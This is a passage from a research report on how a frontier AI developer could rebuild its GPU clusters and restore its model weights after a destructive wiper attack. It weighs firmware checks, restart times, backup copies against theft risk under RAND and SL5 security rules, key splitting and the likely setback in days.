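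At that failure rate, about 190 of the 12,500 servers would need attention. Crusoe's previous tool succeeded only about 30 percent of the time, which would leave 8,750 needing attention. The installation system also has to be large enough. If one installation machine could handle 500 servers at once, it would take 32 hours to install the whole cluster, while 25 machines could finish in 78 minutes. RackN, which sells installation software, says a customer cut the time for a full cluster reset from seven days to 90 minutes. That is a vendor's claim about an unnamed customer, but Crusoe's figures also suggest that automation makes a very large difference.

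A developer loses this advantage if the intruder also destroys the installation system, which holds the software images, the firmware files, the correct settings for each type of server and every machine's network address. *Before first boot* (Akesson, Zhang and Cruz-Albrecht, 2026) mentions dozens of conditions that Crusoe has to meet before it can install a server. Installing 12,500 servers by hand, at half an hour each, would take 50 people 125 hours, or more than five days of round-the-clock work. An offline copy of the whole installation system would probably fit on one tape.

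### Isolating the management network and checking firmware

BMCs also make the cluster vulnerable, because an intruder who controls them can wipe the servers again. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warns that intruders can use a BMC's firmware to control a server and bypass ordinary security tools. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* adds that intruders can alter data on attached disks and spread disruptive instructions across a network.

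Engineers should start by disconnecting the management network, which links the servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs), from everything except a few clean recovery laptops. They should also replace every BMC's password. CISA (2023) noted that organisations often overlook BMC passwords, firmware updates and network separation.

Intruders have attacked BMCs in practice. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* describes malicious firmware in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's controllers. An Iranian security company first saw it in 2020, and only in Iran. More recently, Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability* reported attacks through a flaw in BMC software that several manufacturers use. The flaw lets an intruder take complete control of a server.

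Reinstalling the operating system does not remove malicious firmware. Crusoe's software skips any component that reports the right firmware version, which is sensible in normal operation, but after an attack a compromised controller could report that version falsely. Engineers should rewrite the firmware on every component, whatever version it reports, and plan for 78 minutes per server instead of 20.

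Even rewriting the BMC firmware may not be enough, because Crusoe sends the new version through the BMC itself, and a compromised BMC might report that it installed the firmware when it hadn't. Some servers have a security chip that checks the firmware's signature before it runs and can produce a signed record of what it loaded. On servers without such a chip, a technician can connect a programming device and write the firmware directly. At 15 minutes per server, 50 technicians would need more than 62 hours. If logs stored elsewhere show that the intruder never reached the management network, engineers could reasonably check a sample this way and rewrite the rest remotely.

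Crusoe updates the firmware of six kinds of component, including the BMC, the network cards, the solid-state drives and the board that carries the GPUs. CoreWeave, another GPU cloud company, has added a management computer and a programmable cooling valve to each of its newest racks. Engineers need a trusted copy of the firmware for every such device and a way to check what firmware it is running.

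### Installing a signed image

Engineers build one software image in the isolated recovery environment and sign it with a key stored away from the cluster. Each server checks the signature before starting the image. A compromised BMC may be able to disable this check, so engineers have to deal with the firmware first.

Crusoe erases old disks by having each drive discard its encryption key, which immediately makes the contents unreadable. Before anyone does this, investigators should choose the disks they want to keep, and engineers should look for usable checkpoints on local disks.

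The servers also need the training software. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software images for training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are 25 to 40 GB. If 12,500 servers each fetched 40 GB from one store over a shared 400-gigabit-per-second connection, the copying would take nearly three hours. ByteDance shortens the wait by having servers share pieces of the image and fetch the parts needed for start-up first.

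### Switches, storage and the scheduler

Network switches have their own firmware, settings and passwords, so engineers have to restore them much as they restore the servers. The engineers also need a record of how the cables run. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), about an earlier Olmo model, reports that two new clusters had badly seated cables and the wrong server order in their communication software. The researchers needed close help from the hardware vendors to fix these problems. Wiping a cluster leaves its cables in place but could easily erase the correct server order.

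Restoring storage may take longer than any other step. Large file systems spread each file over many machines, and separate servers hold an index of where the pieces are. If a wiper destroys the index, the data may be intact but unusable, and engineers may have to copy everything back from a backup. Moving 2.7 petabytes took 60 hours in the earlier example. Most hardware tests don't need the restored data, so engineers can run them in the meantime.

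The scheduler should restart with an empty queue, because an old job could contain the intruder's commands. It should accept only servers that have passed their tests.

### Testing the hardware

A server that worked before the attack may fail afterwards, since restarting can expose weak parts and new firmware can change how a device behaves. *Healthy by design* (Akesson and Volta, 2026) describes how Crusoe runs up to 30 tests on each server, covering the server itself, its GPUs and the network between servers. The results help engineers locate faults. For example, if GPUs communicate well within a server but badly between servers, the fault is probably in the network. One test raises and lowers the load 20 times, because some power faults don't appear under a steady load. For new clusters, Crusoe also runs real training jobs across several servers.

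Reflection AI tests every new or repaired server for two to two and a half hours, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Testing the whole example cluster for two and a half hours would use $500,000 of GPU time at $2 per GPU-hour.

That price is worth paying because a single slow server can delay the entire job. *Guard* (2026) calls such machines "grey nodes". They pass the usual short tests, and the communication software can hide a bad link by sending traffic around it. If one grey node cut the job's speed by 10 percent, it would waste $480,000 a day. Engineers should therefore also run a longer test that resembles real training.

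### Restarting the training job

Before using a full cluster, Reflection AI runs the final software and settings on a smaller number of GPUs. Its engineers compare the model's error, time per step and memory use with expected values. When they move between clusters, they also check that the differences in error at each step average out to zero. After an attack, engineers could combine these checks with a replay of a stretch of training on 1,000 GPUs to verify the checkpoint.

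Large jobs restart slowly because most steps have to wait for the one before. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FFTrainer*, timed a restart with an existing system on 128 GPUs:

| Step | Existing system | FFTrainer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | 15 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Fetch and start the software image | 392 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Install extra packages | 421 seconds | 0 seconds |
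| Reconnect the GPUs and load the model | 166 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Total | 994 seconds | 29 seconds |

Reconnecting the GPUs takes longer as clusters grow. Standard software exchanges the GPUs' addresses largely one at a time, then arranges the GPUs in many groups and makes every GPU wait while it sets up each group. The work can grow with the square of the number of GPUs, so doubling the cluster may quadruple the work. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 1,000 seconds for 2,048 GPUs.

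Well-tuned systems are now much faster. ByteDance needed 6.7 seconds for 11,520 GPUs, according to Li and colleagues. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues measured 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000 GPUs. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), also about Meta's systems, reports that the standard software takes over four minutes for 96,000 GPUs. A planner should probably ignore the 1,000-second figure and measure the developer's own cluster.

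In standard software, a GPU can't load its part of the model until the network set-up has given it a number. FFTrainer assigns the parts separately from this set-up, so a GPU can load its part while it reconnects.

Jobs may also copy hundreds of gigabytes of checkpoints and training data per GPU to local storage before they start. At 200 GB per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 20 petabytes, and a storage system that delivers a terabyte a second would take about five and a half hours to supply it. FFTrainer instead sends training data shortly before the GPUs need it, and its buffer for a 70-billion-parameter model holds about 40 megabytes.

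A wipe removes some of FFTrainer's advantages. Like PHOENIX, FFTrainer relies on copies in neighbouring servers' memory, so it would have to load an ordinary checkpoint. It also relies on having the software on every server beforehand. This second advantage matters more, since fetching and installing software took 813 of the 994 seconds, and engineers can restore it by including all the packages in the signed image.

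Loading the checkpoint can take most of the remaining time. The start-up steps that Li and colleagues list took about four and a half minutes for ByteDance's 11,520-GPU job, and loading the checkpoint took more than three of those minutes. The same steps took 16 minutes for a 384-machine job that also handled images.

Even a 17-minute restart hardly matters in a recovery that lasts days, unless engineers have to repeat it many times. One ByteDance job on 4,864 GPUs went through 26 full start-ups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. At 17 minutes each, all 26 would have taken more than seven hours. A freshly rebuilt cluster may well need as many start-ups.

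### Why the whole rebuild takes days

The steps with published times add up to only about four hours:

| Step | Time | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Update all firmware and reinstall | About 78 minutes per server, in parallel | Crusoe |
| Test the hardware | 2 to 2.5 hours per server, in parallel | Reflection AI |
| Start a large job | Usually 6 to 7 minutes, at worst 15 or more | ByteDance, jobs with over 100 GPUs |

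This leaves out investigating the attack, restoring the switches and storage, and fixing whatever doesn't restart. Supercomputer operators' experience suggests that such problems are common even without an attack. In March 2025, planned maintenance on ARCHER2, the UK's national research supercomputer, took 31 hours. It overran because of problems returning the system to service, according to ARCHER2's notices. Its predecessor, ARCHER, had three power failures in June 2020. *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020) records outages of between six hours and two days.

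In the earlier worked example, engineers took 132 hours (five and a half days) from starting work on the network to restarting the training job. That estimate seems about right for a developer whose firmware and installation system survive, though no frontier developer has published a real case to compare it with.

### The supercomputer intrusions of May 2020

In May 2020, intruders broke into academic supercomputers across Europe. The operators of ARCHER, a UK supercomputer, disabled access on 11 May because of a "security exploitation" on its login servers, as SecurityWeek's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020) reported. They restored access on 21 May.

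The warning came from the machine's manufacturer, Cray, by then part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise. According to Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, it started at the Jülich research centre in Germany and passed through Cray's German and British offices. An AI developer's hardware suppliers might also hear of an attack before the developer does, so they need its security team's phone number.

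Before reopening ARCHER, staff reset every user's password and login key, changed the administrators' credentials, and added protection and monitoring. They restored the local file systems to their state before the break-in and scanned the others for altered files. Users then needed both a password and a key to log in. Users made 2,476 self-service requests in May, up from 226 in April, mostly because of the resets.

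Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, which took its Balena cluster offline on 13 May and reopened it on 22 May. An administrator tried to rebuild Balena with a newer release of its operating system but had trouble with the file system, which came from a different vendor. On 20 May the team decided to update the existing release instead. Nobody knew how the intruders had gained administrator rights, so the newer release might not have been any safer. In June 2026, Davenport wrote that the intruders' method was still not publicly known.

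ARCHER had about 118,000 processor cores and Balena about 3,000, yet both were closed for nine or ten days. Since size made so little difference, investigating and making decisions probably took up most of the time at both sites.

These intrusions did not wipe the systems. Neither Simpson and colleagues nor Davenport mentions any destruction of data, and ARCHER's operators said that jobs already running or queued would continue. The Isambard supercomputer, where operators had found no evidence of a break-in, also kept running jobs for a time, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). Its operators then cleared the remaining jobs, installed security updates and reopened one part of the machine before the rest.

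After a wipe, engineers would also have to reinstall the servers and restore the data. But they would have fewer old files to inspect, and a private developer has far fewer outside users than a national supercomputer. Ten days is a reasonable planning figure for recovering a cluster when the investigation is difficult, though recovery could take longer.

### Rented and owned clusters

CoreWeave says that nine of the ten leading model developers use its service. Renting changes who can do each part of the rebuild:

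| Question | Owned cluster | Rented cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the images? | The developer | The provider holds the base system and firmware; the developer holds its own software |
| Who can reinstall the servers? | The developer's staff | The provider; the developer can usually re-create only its own systems on top |
| Who checks the firmware? | The developer | The provider |
| Is there spare capacity? | Only what the developer has bought | Perhaps, if other customers aren't using it |

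Renting a cluster is probably safer than owning one if an intruder has taken over only the developer's accounts. Such an intruder can delete the developer's systems but usually can't reach the provider's BMCs or installation servers. If the intruder attacks the provider itself, the developer can do little except wait for the provider to recover or move to another one.

Moving to other rented servers can bring new faults. Hoffman and Smith draw on two years of managing large GPU fleets at NVIDIA in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026). They warn that cloud companies market their capacity as uniform when it contains varied hardware and hidden differences. A job that ran well on the old cluster may need new settings on its replacement.

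Spare capacity on the scale of a frontier cluster is also hard to find. Crusoe keeps tested spare servers and can typically replace a broken one within minutes, but such a pool is meant for everyday failures and is unlikely to cover thousands of servers at once. The research firm SemiAnalysis has given medal ratings to 37 GPU clouds, but few are likely to have 100,000 idle GPUs. Several smaller clouds together might have enough to restore customers' access to finished models.

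An ordinary uptime guarantee won't solve this problem. Crusoe promises 99.5 percent, which allows 44 hours of downtime a year, and a provider could argue that a deletion made with the customer's own credentials doesn't count. The contract should therefore deal with destructive attacks separately and require the provider to:

- reinstall the whole cluster within a stated number of hours;
- keep the servers reserved for the developer after a deletion, so that no other customer gets them;
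- set aside disks that investigators need before erasing the rest;
- supply signed records of the firmware on each server;
- answer an emergency phone line that doesn't depend on the developer's login;
- offer a stated amount of extra capacity at an agreed price.

The developer should test these promises on a small part of the cluster, because a provider that has never reinstalled a customer's servers in a hurry can only guess how long it will take.

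### If the accelerators have to be replaced

Corrupted firmware can leave a server unable to start, but technicians can often rewrite the chip or replace one board. Ruined GPUs are a much bigger problem. Introl's *GPU Deployment Best Practices* advises allowing six to twelve months and $300 million to buy 10,000 GPUs. These figures are weak evidence because they come from a vendor's blog and lead times change with demand, so a developer should regularly ask its own suppliers for a current estimate.

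Installation can be much quicker than delivery. NVIDIA (2024) reported that xAI's 100,000-GPU Colossus cluster started training 19 days after the first rack arrived. Building the site and the cluster took 122 days. NVIDIA was advertising an unusually fast project and didn't say how many GPUs were running on day 19, so most developers will probably take longer.

A developer whose building, power and cooling survived could therefore hope to resume training about three weeks after new racks started to arrive. With Introl's lead times, that would be roughly seven to thirteen months after ordering them. The wait could be much shorter if a supplier diverted hardware meant for other customers, or longer if an attack ruined a large share of a country's AI hardware and many companies ordered replacements at once.

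Losing a small share of the GPUs would matter much less. If 5 percent were ruined, the rest could continue training, and a 100-day run would take about five days longer.

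## Reconciling more copies with protection against theft

A second copy of a model's weights makes the developer less likely to lose the model, but it also gives thieves another place to steal it from. A good recovery plan adds copies, such as a daily one in a write-once store and a weekly one on tape. Most published security advice for AI developers favors fewer copies because it is meant mainly to prevent theft.

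The risks of loss and theft depend more on the number of separately guarded places that hold copies than on the number of files. If a developer keeps thirty daily checkpoints in one store, a thief has one place to break into, and adding a thirty-first checkpoint barely changes either risk. A copy in another building, under different administrators, does more to protect against loss but also adds more risk of theft.

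### RAND's advice to centralise the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five security levels for AI developers. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considered only theft and left availability out of scope, so its rules were never meant as advice on backups. Several of them affect backups anyway:

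| Level | Rule about copies | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Weights stay on controlled servers, and staff block or hunt down stray copies | No forgotten copy turns up after an attack |
| SL3 | A few central locations; at most 20 people can copy the weights, and several people approve each new copy | The developer can have a backup, but only a planned one |
| SL4 | Physically separate setups, whose total output each year is capped at, for example, 5 percent of the weights' size | Several setups can each hold a copy, but cannot send it over a network |
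| SL5 | A completely isolated network, with at most 50 GB leaving it each month; no way to replace a lost key | Losing the key destroys the copy |

A developer that follows RAND's advice is unlikely to have a copy that survives an attack by chance, as Maersk's directory did on one server, so it has to make copies for that purpose.

At SL5, RAND would let data leave the isolated network only on media too small to hold even a hundredth of the weights. Read literally, this forbids keeping a full backup tape at another site. The one exception is a device that would store the weights and run the model but never release the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. If one existed, it could answer customers' requests, but engineers could not use the backup inside it to resume a training run.

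The experts RAND interviewed agreed much less about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. Some thought the weights could be secure only if no more than a few dozen people had access, while others considered such a strict limit unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about whether limiting outgoing data helps. The strictest rules, which also hamper recovery most, therefore have the weakest support.

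Later work has mostly extended RAND's approach. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national effort to reach the top security level. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same framework to research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads. They recommend dividing this know-how so that fewer machines store it and fewer people know all of it. This protects against spies, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who could reconstruct lost research records from memory.

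Lawmakers have also concentrated on keeping intruders out. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 requires large developers to guard their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). These safeguards would stop some data-wiping malware too, but they don't help a developer rebuild after an attack gets through.

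### The SL5 draft and the off-site copy

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach RAND's top level by 2028 or 2029. In the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published for it in March 2026, four rules affect recovery:

- The network for training and running the most capable models has no connection to outside networks (an air gap). It can cover several sites, joined by encrypted links.
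- Machines that can read the weights sit in a more isolated part of this network, called a weight enclave. Each enclave occupies a single facility. A developer may have several, but may not connect them directly by network.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave.
- Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks or tapes.

Training data, code and research records don't contain the weights, so a developer could presumably still copy them between sites over the encrypted links. The limit applies to checkpoints because they contain the weights.

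The draft does not specify the size of the limit. RAND gives the example of 5 percent a year. For the 2-trillion-parameter model in the checkpoint example, whose weights take up 4 TB, that would allow 200 GB to leave each year, and copying the full 28 TB training state would take 140 years. A thief needs much less data, because a model can still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, which is 1 TB here. Under any such limit, a full backup would therefore take 28 times as long as the theft.

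The off-site copy has to go by road. The first two times below assume one tape drive at 400 megabytes a second, and the third is a guess:

| Step | Hours | Age of the copy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Write 28 TB to tape | 19 | 19 hours |
| Read the tapes back to check them | 19 | 38 hours |
| Approve the transfer and drive to the second site | 22 | 60 hours |

Each copy is two and a half days old when it arrives and, with weekly trips, nine and a half days old just before the next one replaces it. An attack that left only this copy would destroy six days of training on average, worth $28.8 million at the earlier price of $4.8 million a day. Four drives and daily trips would cut the average age to 44 hours and the loss to about $8.8 million. If the extra trips cost $2 million a year, they would be worth making only if the chance of such an attack were above 10 percent a year, so weekly trips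 are probably enough.

They are enough partly because the daily write-once copy can stay inside the enclave, where it would survive most wipers. The tapes protect against a fire, a physical attack or an intruder who gains control of everything in the building.

Restoring the data takes less time than these ages might suggest. The second site would presumably count as an enclave too, with its own limit, so the tapes have to travel back by road. If fetching them takes 12 hours and one drive needs 19 hours to read them, the data is back in 31 hours. In the earlier recovery example, engineers could not start on storage until hour 168, so the tapes would already have arrived. The main drawback of moving tapes by road is therefore that the copy is older.

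Finding authorised people may be a bigger obstacle than distance. The draft requires two of them to be present in any area that holds protected information, and two to approve sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them with the highest clearance. After an attack that erased the company's phones and contact lists, staff would have to find these people without them. The encryption devices on the links between sites also cut the connection when they fail, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Without spares, one broken device could hold up the return of the training data.

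### Where the draft leaves backups

Availability is one of the draft's three stated objectives, alongside confidentiality and integrity. The draft adds to a NIST catalogue that sorts security controls into families. It draws on ten of those families, but not on contingency planning, which covers backups and recovery.

The omission is less serious than it looks because Thiergart and colleagues included only measures that take years to prepare, and they expect SL5 to need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines as well. They plan to map the standard to IL6, the US Defense Department's rules for cloud services that handle secret information. Open Security Architecture's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5 Control Catalogue* shows that NIST's high baseline requires backups, an alternate storage site and a way to recover systems.

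*Contingency Planning (CP)*, a page from FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme, lists 49 controls and enhancements. The enhancements named in Cloudaware's *CP-1 Policy and Procedures* include separate storage for critical information and a requirement for two people to approve deleting a backup.

But a developer can't adopt the old baselines unchanged. Meeting the requirement for an alternate storage site by sending checkpoints over a network would break the enclave rule. The Task Force may also change the list, since *SL5 Control Catalog*, an early online version, starts from IL6 but makes "different selections". A second storage site would also be slow to build. Under the draft's facility rules, it would need shielding against radio signals, double-door entrances, intrusion alarms and, with few exceptions, no windows. The first version is meant to cover measures that take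 a long time to prepare, so a second site belongs in it.

Thiergart and colleagues updated the draft on 4 June 2026. It was still version 0.1, with 43 controls in ten families, so they probably have not added contingency planning. In that update, the SL5 Task Force kept both the availability objective and the physical limit on data leaving an enclave.

### One, two and four copies

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each copy of the weights has a 5 percent chance a year of being lost and a 1 percent chance of being stolen. If losses and thefts are independent across copies, the chance of losing all n copies in a given year is 0.05ⁿ, and the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

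Copies rarely fail independently, because one event can destroy several at once. In the middle columns, each copy still has a 5 percent total chance of loss, but 1 or 4 percentage points of that come from an event that destroys every copy, such as an intruder taking over an account that controls them all.

| Copies | All lost, no common cause | All lost, 1-point common cause | All lost, 4-point common cause | At least one stolen |
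|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% | 4.01% | 1.99% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.00% | 4.00% | 3.94% |

With no common cause of failure, the second copy lowers the chance of total loss by 4.75 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by 0.99 points. It is worth having unless theft is at least 4.8 times as bad as total loss, or about $2.3 billion of damage if total loss means repeating a 100-day run for $480 million.

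The third and fourth copies are much harder to justify. Together they lower the chance of total loss by only a quarter of a percentage point and raise the chance of theft by almost two points. They are worth having only if theft is less than about an eighth as bad as total loss, and few people would accept that for a frontier model.

A large common-cause risk removes most of the benefit of even the second copy. In the 4-point column, the second copy lowers the chance of loss by 0.99 points, exactly as much as it raises the chance of theft. A developer in that position should first give its existing backup separate administrators and logins, because a third copy under the same account would barely reduce the chance of loss.

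Thefts of different copies can also share a cause. If one stolen login gives access to every store, adding copies hardly raises the chance of theft, but the same login can probably delete them all. An attacker who has wiped one copy will also look for the others, so the first column is too optimistic for a deliberate attack.

### Splitting the key

The table assumes that every copy is equally useful to a thief. An encrypted copy is useless without its key, so a thief has to steal the tape from one place and the key from another. But the developer loses the copy if it loses either the tape or the key. A duplicate key would reduce that risk, but it would also give a thief a second opportunity to steal the key.

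Splitting the key avoids this problem. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets any three of five people restore the key, but any two learn nothing about it.

Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a curve that equals 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 2x + 3x², with the 2 and the 3 chosen at random. Each of the five holders gets one point on the curve: 12 at x = 1, 23 at x = 2, then 40, 63 and 92. Any three of these points determine the curve, while many curves of this type pass through any two. The first three holders can therefore recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that two points fit every possible key equally well.

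If each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of losing their piece and a 5 percent chance of having it stolen, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Developer cannot restore the key | Thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Two holders, each with the whole key | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two holders, both needed | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Five holders, any three enough | 0.12% | 0.12% |

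Encrypting the second copy in the earlier comparison with the split key keeps the total chance of theft at about 1 percent, instead of 1.99 percent. The chance of total loss is 0.26 percent, compared with 0.25 percent if the second copy is unencrypted. Almost all the remaining risk of theft comes from the working copy, which the processors must decrypt to use.

These figures hold only if the five pieces are kept separately. If all the holders keep theirs in the company's password vault, an intruder only has to break into the vault. If they all work in one office, a fire could destroy three pieces at once. When three holders combine their pieces, the whole key briefly exists on one machine, so they should do this in the isolated recovery environment and encrypt the next backup with a new key.

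Thiergart and colleagues recommend that operations on the weights require either split knowledge of this kind or approval by several people, and that at least one of the people taking part have the highest clearance. A three-of-five split meets that last condition if at least three of the five have that clearance.

A split key fits less clearly with RAND's SL5 rule against any alternative way to retrieve a key, though the three holders can reasonably be seen as the normal way to retrieve it. With an ordinary key, RAND's rule would make a wiper attack more damaging, because nobody could recover a deleted key. The SL5 draft creates a milder version of this risk by allowing processors to erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. A saboteur might trigger this on purpose, but the developer would lose little if the data also existed elsewhere.

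### Copying less

A developer can also reduce what a thief would gain. It needs an off-site copy of the full training state only for its main run, and only until that run ends. Afterwards it can destroy the optimizer's values and keep the 4 TB of final weights. If it backed up ten models in one vault under one key, a thief could steal all ten in a single burglary.

Models that customers already use may not need another copy. They run in many data centres, and if different administrators control some of these, a wiper is unlikely to reach every one. Models still in training and models that the developer uses only internally are most at risk of total loss, because they exist in the fewest places.

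Another option is to store an early checkpoint off-site instead of the finished model. If the developer of the 100-day run sent only the day-70 checkpoint off-site, it would have to repeat 30 days of training after a total loss, at a cost of $144 million. A thief would get an unfinished model and need a large cluster, suitable data and skilled engineers to complete it.

Storing an early checkpoint works well against criminals but badly against a state that has all three, because the state would still save the first 70 days of training, worth $336 million. An encrypted copy of the latest checkpoint, with its key split among several people, costs the developer much less after an attack and is useless to a thief unless the key leaks too. The early checkpoint makes sense mainly for a developer that doesn't trust its own key holders.

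Weights that open only on approved hardware would be less attractive to steal. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard, aims to restrict weights in this way, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Such a lock could also shut out the developer if an attack ruined the approved machines. Before relying on one, a developer should approve replacement hardware at a second site and try restoring a backup there.

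### Whether theft or sabotage is worse

People who rank theft as the worse outcome point out that nobody can undo it. A developer that loses a model can train another, but a thief can copy stolen weights endlessly and run them without restrictions or monitoring. RAND accordingly ranks the secrecy of the weights well above availability at SL5, even if the system is down. The developer also pays for most of a lost training run, whereas a stolen model could harm the public by helping someone build a weapon. A developer that considers only its own losses may therefore keep more copies than the public would want.

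The case for worrying more about sabotage depends on how far a rival is behind the leading developer. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from research inside the company, including work on the next model. If so, a delay would matter more than lost sales. Suppose a wipe would set the leader back three months. A rival a year behind could gain up to a year by stealing the model, so theft is the better choice. A rival one month behind could gain at most a month by stealing it, but a wipe would still set the leader back three months. On this reasoning, sabotage becomes more attractive than theft once the rival's lag is shorter than the setback it could cause.

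This argument is sound for a close rival but leaves out other thieves. A terrorist group gains just as much from a stolen model when the leading developers are equally advanced. Theft can also stay secret and be repeated, while a state may hold back from a wipe because it is obvious at once and invites retaliation. The SL5 draft leaves the question open, making the choice of building rules depend on whether the developer wants protection only against theft of weights and keys or also against threats such as sabotage.

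An attacker can both steal data and destroy the original, as Sony Pictures' attackers did when they stole its files before wiping its machines. If a developer kept only one copy of its best model, an attacker who did the same would have the only remaining copy. Even someone concerned only with theft should therefore want a second copy, provided it is kept offline and encrypted with a split key.

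## How long a frontier developer would be set back

No frontier developer has published an account of recovering from a wiper, so anyone estimating the setback has to add it up from its parts. The developer has to remove the intruder and rebuild its systems, then repeat whatever training the attack destroyed:

setback = R + L ÷ (c × e)

The rebuilding time in days is R = L / (c × e), where L is the lost training, counted in days on the cluster that did it, c is the size of the developer's present cluster as a multiple of the old one, and e is how many times less computing the same result takes with current methods. A developer that lost yesterday's training still has the same cluster and methods, so c and e are both 1 and repeating the work takes as long as it did the first time. If it lost an older model and has since doubled its cluster and halved the computing it needs, c and e are both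 2 and it can repeat four days of training in one.

Most companies hit by state wiper attacks took between nine days and a month to restore their core systems. In the worked example of a cluster recovery, it took eleven and a half days to restart the training job. Ten to thirty days is therefore a reasonable range for R, as long as the hardware still works and a usable copy of the identity system survives.

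### Retraining a lost model

Suppose a developer finished a 90-day training run eight months ago, and an attack destroyed every copy of the resulting model but left the code and data intact. If the computing needed to train the model has halved since then, repeating the run takes 90 ÷ 2 = 45 days. If the cluster has also doubled in size, it takes 90 ÷ (2 × 2) = 22.5 days.

Doubling in eight months is realistic. *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, reports in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, spending would grow by factors of about 2.5 and 2.1 in eight months. But some of the money pays for answering customers' requests, and the training cluster may grow more slowly than the total.

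Ninety days may be too short an estimate for the original run. According to Epoch AI, training time for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and on that trend it would reach a limit of about nine months in 2027. Chips and methods improve so fast that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later, and the same improvements make it quick to repeat an old run. If the trend has held, the longest runs now last about seven and a half months, or 225 days. Repeating one of those would take 113 days if it needed half as much computation, and 56 days if the cluster had also doubled in size.

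After the training run finishes, engineers still have to post-train the model, so that it follows instructions and solves problems, and then test it. Developers publish little about how long this takes. If post-training takes 30 days, testing takes 20 and failed starts add another 10, the 45-day retraining becomes 105 days and the 23-day one becomes 83. Doubling the cluster would then shorten the whole job by only about a fifth, unless it also sped up the other work.

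Ten days for failed starts seems reasonable because a bigger cluster usually means newer chips, and the old software may not run well on them. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes problems in training Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 60 servers with NVIDIA's then-new B200 chips, a tiny cluster by frontier standards. Parts of the standard software didn't yet support the chips. Training speed fell by 22 percent when the engineers went from 16 servers to 60, and they had to retune the system to restore it. At one point, loading the data took more than eight hours.

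#### Whether to repeat the old run at all

The developer bought its extra processors for the next model, so every day spent retraining the old model delays the next one. Suppose the next model needs 90 days of training on the present cluster, and the attack destroyed its progress after 50 days. Once the cluster works again, restarting the next model immediately would delay it by those 50 days. Repeating the old model's training run first would delay it by 73 days, because that run takes 23 days.

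Most developers should probably skip retraining the old model if they can offer customers something else in the meantime. A developer might still want the model back if its researchers depend on it or if it brings in most of the revenue. In that case, a smaller model trained in a week or two might be good enough.

### How fast the required computing falls

The halving in the example is based on a figure from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND, who write that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency per year. The figure covers language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, before developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer.

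Newer estimates are similar or higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three, with halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The six-month figure is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The seven-and-a-half-month figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured how fast the price of running models of a given quality fell, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, but a model that is cheaper to run isn't necessarily cheaper to train.

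Anson Ho gives a much higher best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from February 2026: about tenfold a year for all training, including post-training. Ho's 80 percent range runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and Ho admits that the guess might change from one day to the next. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes beyond even that range. For the 90-day run finished eight months ago, the yearly rate makes a large difference:

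| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over eight months | Retraining, same cluster | Retraining, doubled cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 57 days | 28 days |
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 43 days | 22 days |
| 10 times | 4.6 times | 19 days | 10 days |
| 50 times | 13.6 times | 7 days | 3 days |

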